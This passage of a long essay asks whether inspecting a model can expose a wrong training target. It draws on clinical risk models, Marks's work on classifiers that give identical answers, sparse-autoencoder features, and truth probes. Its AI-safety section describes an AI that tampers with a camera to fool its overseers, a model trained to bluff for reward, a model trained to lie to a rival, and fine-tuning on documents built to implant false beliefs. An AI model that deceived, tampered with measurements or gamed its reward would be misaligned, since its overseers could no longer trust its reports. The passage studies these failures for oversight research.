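The doctors recognized the asthma rule as strange because they already knew about asthma. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) tried to find such patterns with less specific knowledge. They assume that risk normally rises smoothly as a blood test worsens, whereas doctors often begin treatment at a round number. If the treatment works, recorded deaths may drop suddenly at that number, or the sickest patients may do better than moderately sick ones. In simulations, the risk curve jumped when a badly placed threshold was followed strictly, and rose to a peak and then fell when it was followed more loosely.

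They test for a jump by comparing two versions of a curve. One is the learned curve f, and the other, f̃, replaces the step at a given threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring points. The test statistic is the difference in how well the two versions account for the recorded outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large positive value is evidence of a real step. To find reversals, the method looks for places where the curve changes direction. It counts only peaks, because a valley usually doesn't indicate a problem. For many blood tests, very low and very high values are both dangerous, and the healthy range lies between them.

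The researchers applied this to three collections of intensive-care records from one American hospital, gathered over several decades. In all three, the risk of death was low for patients with normal blood sodium, 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. It rose above that range, as expected, but began to fall at about 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although such a high level is a medical emergency. Creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, showed a similar reversal. In the most recent collection, risk was highest for patients with moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and dropped sharply for patients with more severe kidney failure.

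The most recent collection also recorded treatments, so the researchers could check their explanation. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium had passed 150, close to where the risk curve turned. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6. The rise at 6 fits the fall in deaths among the most severe cases better than the rise at 3, where risk is near its highest.

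Some of the curves also changed over the years. Blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure, had a strong effect on risk in the oldest records and a much weaker one in the newest. Biology can't have changed that quickly, so this supports the idea that the curves partly reflect medical practice. Lengerich and colleagues accept that firm causal conclusions would need prospective studies, and that some jumps may come from sparse data at extreme values. Even so, their evidence about treatment is better than in the asthma case, where, by Caruana's 2017 account, the doctors said only that asthmatics had "probably" received faster and more intensive care.

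The sodium curve is the most encouraging of these results for someone who wants to detect wrong targets by inspection. An inspector with hardly any medical training and no measurements of untreated risk could still be suspicious of it, because a more extreme abnormality should not be safer. But the method works only if treatment visibly changes a curve's shape. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, so its records contain no untreated patients for comparison. If the aspirin lowered everyone's risk by a similar amount, the curves would keep their ordinary shapes but sit too low.

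The tests would not have caught the asthma rule either. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so the predicted risk can't rise and then fall across its values, and a step between the only two values isn't suspicious. Someone still has to know whether asthma should raise or lower the risk.

### When every method finds the same pattern

Lengerich and colleagues also reanalysed the old pneumonia records. After they adjusted for the other inputs, the odds of death were more than 30 per cent lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20 per cent lower for those with asthma and 18 per cent lower for those with chronic lung disease. They report that these results do not depend on the model class or algorithm. This is consistent with the earlier work, in which the asthma pattern appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model.

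These methods have different weaknesses. Logistic regression can't represent a curve that bends, while a model made of trees can easily fit a step to random variation. A fault caused by one method's weakness is unlikely to appear in all of them, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern comes from the records rather than the fitting. This makes most kinds of learned bug unlikely.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that the target is wrong, because methods also agree about other peculiarities of the data. In the pneumonia records, 91 per cent of patients have a heart rate of zero, which staff entered when the rate was normal or when nobody had measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so any method trained on these records would have to estimate risk in that range without data. Many kinds of model would also learn a shortcut such as the surgical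 ink in the skin-lesion images, but a test on unmarked lesions can expose it. A test on new patients would not expose the asthma pattern as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics in the same way.

The pattern might also be partly right for the hospital's purpose. The doctors had offered two explanations for it, and the graph looks the same under either. The first was that hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively, which makes recorded deaths a misleading guide to who can safely go home. The second was that asthmatics watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. If they arrive earlier in the illness, some of their lower risk is real when the hospital has to decide, and deleting the asthma term would discard useful information.

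Evidence from another disease suggests that admission to intensive care may not fully explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis* compared patients who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of those with stable asthma had died, against 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. Only 125 patients had stable asthma, the death rates are unadjusted, and sepsis is not pneumonia, so the comparison doesn't overturn the doctors' account. But it is a reason to check that account before editing a model that will help decide who gets a bed.

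### What the reader has to know

The pneumonia project also shows that people can miss a problem in a readable model. Caruana writes that the 1990s rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not discover that those conditions also appeared protective until they had the additive model. But the team had chosen logistic regression for use with patients, and anyone could have read its weights. If the chest-pain pattern appears in every class of model, it was probably in those weights, and according to the 2015 paper, the original team did not recognize it. A lower risk for patients with past chest pain is less startling than a lower risk for asthmatics, and it seems that nobody questioned it.

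The asthma effect was easy to notice because treatment had been effective enough to reverse its direction. If treatment had removed most but not all of the extra danger from asthma, the graph would have shown asthma raising the risk slightly. A doctor would probably have accepted that, although the model would still have understated the danger of sending asthmatics home. The same could be true of any term in the model that looks right. Cancer raises the predicted risk of death, as doctors expect, but they can't tell from the graph whether it would raise the risk much more among untreated patients.

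Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, trained an additive model on 15,589 stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 of the model's graphs in four hours. They judged that 13 contradicted medical knowledge, 8 reflected quirks in how the hospital had produced the data, and 17 were impossible to interpret. They removed 18 graphs.

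Some of these discoveries were valuable. The inspection revealed that several graphs for a blood-clotting test were useless for future patients because the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, a problem nobody had raised before. But the team noticed that they tended to invent explanations for graphs without clear evidence. When a graph was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the model had found something real. Most graphs looked at least partly problematic, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have set a different threshold for what was acceptable.

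A language model can now supply much of the medical knowledge. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) had GPT-4 look for surprising or anti-causal patterns in the pneumonia model's creatinine curve. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, ran a much stricter test with GPT-6 Astra. They trained models on records from a large stroke trial and planted a single flaw in each of 24 copies. In eight copies, the flaw reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that age, for example, might appear protective. The language model could not see inside the copies and could only request predictions for patients it made up. It found the reversed factor in 21 of 24 runs, missing only the smallest reversal, though its instructions had told it to look for effects that contradict medical knowledge.

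These results suggest that people can find a wrong sign even in a model they can't read. The 1990s team could have given their neural network the same patient record with and without asthma and compared the two predictions. A glass-box model shows the effect of asthma without anyone having to think of testing for it, but a persistent auditor can now run thousands of such tests on a black box.

Liu and Yang's planted reversals were learned bugs because they made the models disagree with the patient records, whereas the asthma rule agreed with them. Both look the same to someone who sees only the predictions, because in each case a known danger appears to be protective. Outcome data are needed to distinguish them. If the odd relationship also holds among new patients with recorded outcomes, the model has learned something true about its label, and the label or the data may be at fault. If it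 doesn't hold, the error is probably in the model.

Many surprises seem to be mistakes of that second kind. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models that Liu and Yang had left unflawed. Only 11 per cent of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of relationships chosen at random. Weak but genuine relationships could also have failed this test, so the share that are genuine may be somewhat higher. Still, a reader who treated every odd-looking curve as evidence of a wrong target would usually be wrong. The repeated appearance of the sodium and asthma patterns therefore matters more than their oddness.

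### Whether a health-cost model would look odd

If the developers of the health-cost algorithm had built it as an additive model, its graphs would probably have shown that heart failure and kidney disease each raise the score, and that patients who cost more last year score higher. A clinician who thought the score measured need would find this sensible. Unequal spending on equally sick people can change the height of a curve without changing its direction, and few clinicians could say how high the curve for kidney disease should be.

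Race was not an input, so there would have been no graph for it. If the developers had included race, the model would probably have contained a term that lowered the score for Black patients. A clinician who knew that Black patients were no healthier might well have asked why. Caruana recommends keeping race in a model during training so that people can see what the model learned from it and then remove the bias.

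But even without the race term, the algorithm would still have predicted cost rather than need. It also used each patient's past spending, which was lower for equally sick Black patients for the same reasons as their future spending. The graph for past spending would have looked reasonable, but past spending would still have lowered these patients' scores.

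## The view that it depends on telling intended from unintended features apart

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher now at Anthropic, thinks that looking inside a model can reveal whether it reaches its answers in the intended way, as long as people can tell the features it should use from the ones it shouldn't (*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, 2024). If they can't, inspection replaces a hard question about the model with an equally hard one about its parts. This condition would explain why a clinician can see that asthma shouldn't protect anyone from pneumonia, but has no similar reason to object when past spending raises a health-cost score.

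### Two classifiers with identical answers

Developers often reward AI systems for outputs that human evaluators approve of, and Marks worries that people can approve of things they don't want. In his example, AI systems guard a diamond that overseers check through a camera. One system stops thieves, another lets them take the diamond and tampers with the camera, and the overseers approve of both. Marks makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody can tell a good model from a bad one by its outputs. Overseers can then judge a model only by how it arrives at its outputs, an approach he calls cognition-based oversight.

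He turns this into a precise problem about classifiers. A task described in ordinary language, such as labelling factual statements true or false, fixes the correct answer Y* for every input. One classifier, f₁, roughly performs the task. Another, f₂, performs a different and perhaps closely related task. On an ambiguous set of inputs A, they are behaviourally identical:

f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x in A

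An investigator receives examples from A, along with both networks and their activations, and must decide which classifier is more accurate on the whole task. More testing on A can't help, because the two classifiers always give the same answers there.

In the strict version of the problem, the investigator has no classification data from outside A. In the relaxed version, the investigator also has unlabelled inputs from outside A, and can use them to find cases where the classifiers disagree, but not to learn which one is right. Both versions allow other unlabelled data, such as the text used to train an underlying language model. Marks would prefer progress on the strict version because he isn't sure that developers will have many inputs from outside A when it matters.

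### Professors, nurses and 67 features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried a simple case of the strict problem. They took professional biographies labeled by job and gender and built a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They also set aside a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to separate professors from nurses.

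In the balanced set, gender carries no information about profession. A classifier that used only gender would score 100 per cent accuracy on gender and 50 per cent on profession, and a perfect profession classifier would have the reverse scores. The trained classifier scored 87 per cent on gender and 62 per cent on profession, so it had mostly learned gender.

The researchers wanted to discover this without the balanced set. They trained sparse autoencoders on many parts of the language model. Each one rewrites an activation vector x as

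x = Σ aᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents feature i, aᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To find the features that mattered to the classifier, the researchers estimated what would happen if they switched each one off:

effect of feature i = m(x with aᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

The quantity m is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label, so a large positive effect means that the classifier fits its labels worse without the feature. Computing every effect exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients. They kept the 67 features whose effects were above their chosen threshold.

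They then tried to name each feature by reading the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large collection of text, and checking which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature responded to words like "nurse" and "nursing", and another to female names. A third had no clear pattern in its inputs, but it made "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely. They judged that 55 of the 67 features concerned gender and had no bearing on the task.

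That list alone suggested that the classifier would fail on male nurses and female professors. The researchers then repaired the classifier by fixing the 55 features at zero. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set. The last column shows profession accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
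| Probe restricted to named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 removed, final layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the gender features raised profession accuracy to 89 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original, confounded biographies raised it to 93 per cent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The confounded labels were safe to reuse because, without those features, the classifier could fit them only by using profession.

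The human judgements did at least as well as a selection made with labels. When the researchers instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, which requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without, profession accuracy was again 88.5 per cent, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9 per cent. The sparse autoencoders also mattered, because readers could make sense of hardly any of the network's individual neurons. The advantage over a simpler method is more modest. A probe that uses only how closely a biography matches a list of named concepts reached 83.3 per cent, also without balanced labels.

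An auditor could also have changed "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography and watched the prediction. But this creates an input from outside the ambiguous set. The auditor also has to suspect gender first, which the feature list alone would have led them to do. Changing one word is unusually easy. If every image of sick patients came from one hospital and every image of healthy patients from another, an auditor would struggle to make a convincing image that broke the pattern.

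### Whether naming the features brings in outside data

A commenter on Marks's post questioned whether the experiment solved the strict version. The Pile probably contains text about male nurses and female professors, on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree. If people could name the features mainly because of such text, the method used information from outside the ambiguous set and was closer to the relaxed version.

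Marks replied that he strongly expected a reader could name the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. Some features are active only on female pronouns, and a reader would notice that in the nurses' biographies. The reader couldn't strictly rule out that such a feature responds only to female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks called that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". He conceded that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

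He is probably right about pronouns, but his answer was a prediction rather than a further experiment, and it covers only the naming step. Pythia learned from broad text in which gender and profession vary separately, which may be why it had separate features for them. If it had been trained only on text about male professors and female nurses, it might not have had separate features to find. This outside information helps someone who wants a working classifier, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about models trained from scratch on one institution's records, such as most of the medical models in the earlier examples.

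### Later tests of the method

In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), another team repeated the biographies experiment with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts and reported a further 1.7 per cent gain in profession accuracy. The replication is useful, but it used the same task.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders, trained on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Each test starts with a deliberately biased classifier, sets a small number of features to zero and measures how much accuracy on the intended label improves. For most designs, the score got worse as the autoencoder grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The researchers suspect that a large autoencoder splits one concept into many narrow features. An inspector would then have more features to find,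 and missing some could leave much of the unintended signal in place. One design, which learns coarse and fine features together, generally improved with size.

The benchmark also leaves out the human judgement on which Marks's argument depends. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the automated version chooses features with a probe trained to predict gender. In the original experiment, people had to judge which signal was unintended, but here the probe's training target already specifies it. A high score shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession, which is necessary for the method but not sufficient.

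Even for that narrower purpose, the benchmark seems unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores based on removing 500 features fell as an autoencoder was trained, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better than trained ones. On artificial data with known true features, the score was negatively correlated with an autoencoder's real quality when the test removed many features. Chanin, who helped create the benchmark, concludes that nobody should use this metric to evaluate autoencoders. The apparent harm from larger autoencoders may therefore be partly an artefact of the metric. The original result doesn't depend on this metric, since Marks and colleagues directly measured accuracy on balanced biographies.

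A feature that seems to represent a concept is also weaker evidence than it looks that the network computes with that concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only 3 to 8 per cent worse at detecting a known concept from their five best features. This is less of a problem for the biographies experiment, because switching off the supposed gender features did remove most of the classifier's dependence on gender.

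### When the labels contradict the intended quantity

The biographies have an ambiguous target, because every training label was correct but gender fitted the labels equally well. With a wrong target, some of the labels contradict the intended quantity.

The early steps of the method still work when the labels are wrong. Researchers train the autoencoders without the task's labels, so errors in the labels don't affect that step. They can also still rank features by their effect on accuracy, which should pick up any feature that helps the model predict the labels' errors. People can then flag the features that the model shouldn't use for the task, if they can recognize them.

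What happens after the removal depends on the information that remains. Write the label once more as the true value plus an error, Y = Y* + B, and let X′ be the information left after someone has removed the suspicious features. Retraining on the old labels then pushes the classifier towards

E[Y | X′] = E[Y* | X′] + E[B | X′]

In the biographies experiment, B was zero for every training example, so the last term vanished. With a wrong target, B is often nonzero, and retraining teaches the model whatever part of the error is still predictable from X′.

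Sometimes this is harmless. Suppose that half of the professors are women, and that a recruiter has mislabelled half of those women as nurses but labelled everyone else correctly. A classifier that can use gender will learn that a woman with a professor's biography has a 50 per cent chance of the label "nurse", and that a man has no chance. If an inspector removes all information about gender and retrains the classifier, it will give every professor's biography a 25 per cent chance of that label. It will therefore call them all professors, although a quarter of their training labels are still wrong. So the method can correct for a wrong target when a few recognizable features account for the whole error.

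The feature list would look much the same whether the recruiter had mislabelled women or the training set had contained no female professors, with gender near the top in both cases. A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to remove the gender features, retrain, and measure accuracy on held-out labels from the same source. If the training set had no female professors, profession alone can fit the labels, so accuracy should mostly recover. If the recruiter mislabelled women, accuracy should stay lower, because gender helps to predict the labels. This test could mislead if profession is much harder than gender to infer from a biography. In this example, someone could also settle the question by reading a few biographies next to their labels, but that check isn't available when the inputs don't reveal the intended quantity.

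### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks expects his method to fail on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes as extracting what a model knows about the world when its outputs give an incomplete picture. The usual account contrasts a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, with a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

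In Marks's version, a language model is better informed than the smartest humans. One classifier built on it labels a statement by the model's best guess about its truth, and the other by a smart human's best guess. The classifiers agree on the ambiguous set, which consists of statements that people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France". He thinks the autoencoders and the ranking of features would mostly work, though he worries that autoencoders miss part of what a network does. He expects the naming step to "completely fail". One classifier may have a feature for "true" and the other a feature for "true according to smart humans", and he doesn't know how anyone would tell them apart.

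The difficulty comes from naming features by their inputs and outputs. The two truth features are active on the same statements, except where smart humans are mistaken. To use such a statement to tell the features apart, an inspector would have to know that humans are mistaken about it, which is the knowledge the inspection was supposed to extract.

Searching for truth by its logical properties doesn't get round this, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They examined a method that trains a probe without labels. For each question, the probe gives a probability p⁺ when the text ends with "yes" and p⁻ when it ends with "no", and training minimizes

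[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, and the second favours confident answers. Truth satisfies both, but so does any other yes-or-no property h of the questions, because setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero.

The same thing happened in experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave it film reviews and added a randomly chosen sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Probes trained by this method, and by two others that use no labels, predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, and almost half of the consistency-trained probes still learned her opinion on one group of articles. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods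 of this kind to confuse a model's knowledge with that of someone it is simulating.

These results are stronger evidence against automatic searches than against Marks's procedure, in which people read the features. The network's activations contained both Alice's opinion and the review's sentiment, and a person who saw a feature respond to "Alice thinks" could easily name it. A feature for the opinion of smart humans in general would be harder to identify, because no similar phrase marks that opinion.

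Marks hopes to name features by their role in the network's computation, including which other features feed into them. As an example of what this might reveal, another commenter on his post said it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for the questioner's intelligence to choose its answer, and not merely the phrasing. Some newer tools train a second model to describe activations in words, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model, with access to the model's own internal states. These tools may produce better names, but if their training examples come only from cases that people can check, they could learn to apply "true" to what people believe as easily as to what is true.

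He also looks for problems in which the unintended features would be easier to spot. A classifier that predicts whether a diamond appears on camera must use information about the camera, but one that predicts whether the diamond is still there does not always need to. He proposes testing interpretability tools on the datasets from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). These include a trusted set, in which the measurements are known to be correct, and untrusted inputs without correct labels. The paper suggests that interpretability might help isolate the truth when researchers already know something about how the inputs, measurements and tampering are related.

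Even a well-named feature may not persuade anyone by itself. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence of a model's bad aims has to rest at least partly on what the model does. Evidence from its internals could be enough if it also predicts the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues got that kind of support from the balanced biographies, but nobody has an equivalent set for statements that no human can judge.

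### Telling need from cost

Suppose a hospital trained a language model to predict patients' costs from their notes, and an inspector listed the features that mattered most. The inspector could easily see that some of them, such as the type of insurance, the distance to the clinic or a history of missed appointments, were not signs of need. The stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening had predictors of this sort, and the British model of benefit fraud might too, if one of its features responded to trouble with forms.

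Most of the important features would probably be harder to sort into intended and unintended. Kidney failure, dialysis and earlier hospital stays are all related to both need and cost, so removing them would discard much of the model's information about need. The harm in the health-cost audit came from unequal spending on equally sick patients. That difference can be spread across dozens of features that each look medically sensible, and if some were removed, retraining on costs would restore much of it from the remaining features.

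A network might also have one feature for "seriously ill" and another for "seriously ill according to the records". The two would be active together for patients who see doctors regularly. Only the first would be active for a patient whose illness nobody had diagnosed, but an inspector reading the notes couldn't identify that patient, just as Marks's inspector can't identify the statements that smart humans get wrong.

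Medicine is the easier case in one respect, because a blood test can detect undiagnosed kidney disease without anyone needing superhuman ability. With test results for enough patients, an inspector could check which feature correlates with illness and which with the records. But the inspector could also use those results to audit the model's scores against actual illness, without examining its internals. The features would then be more useful for explaining or repairing the fault than for finding it.

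The trusted set in the tampering benchmark suggests another approach. A hospital could train only on patients whose costs it believes fairly reflect their needs, perhaps those with good insurance and a clinic nearby. This would turn a wrong target into something closer to an ambiguous one, where removing features and retraining is safer. But the hospital would have to know which patients those are, and it would leave out the people the original label served worst.

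These approaches all also assume that the network represents need separately from cost. A language model trained on broad text may well do this, since people often write about patients who need care and don't get it. But if a model is trained only to predict costs from billing records, its training objective doesn't reward separating the two.

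## Whether the weights hold any evidence about the intended quantity

A network trained from scratch on billing records can learn only what those records contain. Write D for the training data, T for the training procedure and R for the random choices along the way, such as the starting weights. Together they determine the finished weights W:

W = T(D, R)

Anyone who had all three could repeat the training and get the same weights. Seeing the weights would therefore not change what that person ought to believe about the intended quantity Y*:

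P(Y* | D, T, R, W) = P(Y* | D, T, R)

The view that inspecting a model couldn't reveal a wrong target relies on something like the argument that inspection can make the data easier to read, as the 1990s rule learner did with the asthma pattern, but can't add information to it. On this argument, if the records don't show whether cost is a fair measure of need, the weights don't either.

Records often leave the intended quantity undetermined because the label combines it with an error. If the label is Y = Y* + B, where Y* is the intended quantity and B is the error, we can add any quantity h to Y* and subtract it from B without changing Y. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on this fact in a study of models that learn from imperfect labellers.

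In one of their examples, each input has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A labeller assigns the label 2u + z + v. The model can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The true target is ½u + v in one possible world and −½u − v in another. The inputs, labels and trained model are identical in both worlds, but the model's average squared error is 1 higher than the labeller's in the first and 3 lower in the second.

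Li and Cai prove that, without true labels, every method of judging whether training has helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data and retraining. Some true labels would settle the question, and the number needed depends on how much of the target is still in doubt, not on the size of the model's representation. The proof assumes squared error and a learner that is linear in its labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network. But moving h from one term to the other works for any model, because it leaves the training data unchanged.

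### Two patients and two meanings of need

Suppose a hospital's records fit this formula exactly:

cost = 1,500 × conditions + 300 × specialist visits

A model trained on these records learns the two weights. Patient P has five chronic conditions and made one specialist visit, so the model predicts a cost of 7,800. Patient Q has four conditions and made seven visits, so the model predicts 8,100. If the hospital's care programme has one place left, Q gets it.

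Whether Q should get it depends on what the hospital means by need. If need is the amount of care a patient will use, cost measures it and the ranking is right. If need is the number of conditions, P should come first. In both cases the weights are 1,500 and 300, feature attribution would assign 2,100 of the 8,100 to Q's visits, and a held-out test against recorded costs would find no error.

The weight on visits is a clue for an inspector who knows that visits also reflect access to care. P, for example, may have fewer visits because the nearest specialist is two hours away. But knowing this doesn't settle the ranking. Both patients score 7,750 if each visit counts for 250, and Q stays ahead at any higher weight. The inspector would have to know whether a visit, purely as a sign of illness, deserves more or less than 250, and neither the weights nor the cost records contain that information.

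A coding error could even improve the ranking. If one halved the model's learned weight on visits, to 150, the model would predict 7,650 for P and 7,050 for Q. An ordinary test would catch the error because Q's predicted cost would be 1,050 too low. But if need is the number of conditions, the faulty model ranks the two patients correctly, and a developer who fixed the error would cause the model to rank Q above P again.

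### What the weights can tell someone who knows less

The argument compares the weights with complete knowledge of the data, the procedure and the random choices, which few inspectors have. An outsider given only the two-weight model could guess from the size of the numbers that it predicts an amount of money. That guess concerns the label rather than need, but knowing the label can matter a great deal, as it did in the health-cost audit.

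Even an inspector who has all the data may not be able to find the important patterns in it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) use the concept of usable information, which is the information an observer with limited computing power can extract. A trained model can contain more usable information than its training data, because training has already done some of the computation needed to find the patterns, as it had for the doctors who read the asthma rule.

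Domain knowledge explains why inspection can still be useful, though it doesn't refute the argument, because it comes from outside the model. An inspector can learn from the weights what to ask about. It is particularly useful to know how the labels were produced. Li and Cai show that if someone knows the exact rule by which each labeller turned the truth into labels, the labels determine part of the target, and fewer true labels are needed to determine the rest. A hospital that knew precisely how distance from a clinic lowers spending could work backwards in the same way.

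An inspector can also apply such knowledge without examining the model's internals. Coston proposes a statistical test in which the evaluator names one or more acceptable proxies for the intended quantity, and one impermissible proxy that the model should not predict. The test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome, then checks whether the average prediction error is lower for every acceptable proxy than for the impermissible one. In an admissions example, the model passed when the impermissible proxy was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the test is designed mainly to avoid passing a bad model.

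Our hospital could name frequent specialist visits as the impermissible proxy and a high number of conditions as the acceptable one. It would need records of both for the same patients, and someone would first have to suspect that visits were acting as a proxy. Reading the weights could prompt that suspicion, as could talking to a doctor.

### When a model already knew the right answer

A language model fine-tuned to predict a hospital's costs has already learned from a great deal of other text. If it learned something about need from that text, its weights may hold evidence about Y* that the hospital's records lack. This is the most important limit to the argument, and it raises the practical questions of whether such knowledge survives training on wrong labels and whether an inspector can find it.

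Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward designed to favour some false answers. Each puzzle gives facts and if-then rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list. The model received a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and r for answering "underivable" only if the list was correct. If the model gets the list right with probability p, an honest answer to an underivable puzzle scores pr on average, so bluffing with "derivable" scores higher when b is larger than pr.

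In ten runs the model's honesty collapsed, and it said "underivable" for at most a fifth of the underivable puzzles. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to the model's activations to separate the two kinds of puzzle. Applied unchanged to the collapsed models, the probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AU-ROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But with its original cutoff, it called 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable puzzles derivable, much as the models themselves did. An inspector who trusted that cutoff would have concluded that the models now believed their answers. The inspector would need some puzzles with known answers to see that the activations still distinguished the two kinds and that only the probe's scores had shifted.

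The model in this experiment could already do the task before training with the faulty reward, when 77 per cent of its lists passed the check. The result is good evidence that a wrong reward can leave earlier knowledge in place, but it comes from one small model and one artificial task.

A probe can also mislead an inspector who has correct answers only for the easy cases. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for telling an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and telling a rival the opposite. The model learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with the ally, scored an AU-ROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

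The truth was still in the activations, but the first probe's training examples could not distinguish it from the rewarded answer. With the ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe could have been reading either. This is Marks's problem of two identical classifiers, applied to the probe instead of the model. A hospital would have the same problem if it fitted a probe for need only on patients whose costs matched their needs. The second probe avoided it because Jayabahu supplied the true bit for cases where it differed from the rewarded answer (and about twice as many examples). The prompt also stated the true bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit, three attempts to train it to deceive only the rival failed.

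Training on false material sometimes changes what probes find. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They repeated this for claims of varying plausibility. Truth probes fitted on general-knowledge questions then classified most of the false claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

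In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true from false across topics, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier news events. The facts were implanted with persuasive documents rather than labels, so this result may not carry over to a model trained on costs. It still suggests that plausible errors are the hardest to find, and that the use of cost as a measure of need could be hard to detect because it is so plausible.

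An older experiment comes closest to the case of a wrong training label. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned 96 models on 12 tasks, using correct labels when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and wrong labels when the name was Bob. The wrong labels followed rules, as bad proxies do. In one task, which asked whether a review was positive, Bob's label recorded only whether the review contained a word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

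The team fitted probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that only predicted Bob's answers would average an AU-ROC of 0.53 against the truth, while one with full access to the models' latent knowledge would average 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher. Probes on middle layers did best, and those on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's output.

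This suggests that probes could do more than an outcome audit. Doctors could judge need for some clear-cut patients, and a probe fitted to their judgements might estimate need for harder cases that nobody had judged. But the models had also been trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. A hospital model trained only on costs gets no such labels for need, and it can be much harder to tell how ill a patient is than whether a film review is favourable.

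### How the evidence differs for a bug and a wrong target

An inspector can look for four main kinds of evidence. The table shows what each would look like under the two faults, assuming the inspector can test the model on new cases with recorded labels.

| Evidence | Learned bug | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit to the label Y | Predictions miss the labels of some new cases | Predictions fit new labels well |
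| Change across retraining | The fault often varies with the random seed, unless faulty data or code caused it | The fault usually persists, because every copy learns from the same labels |
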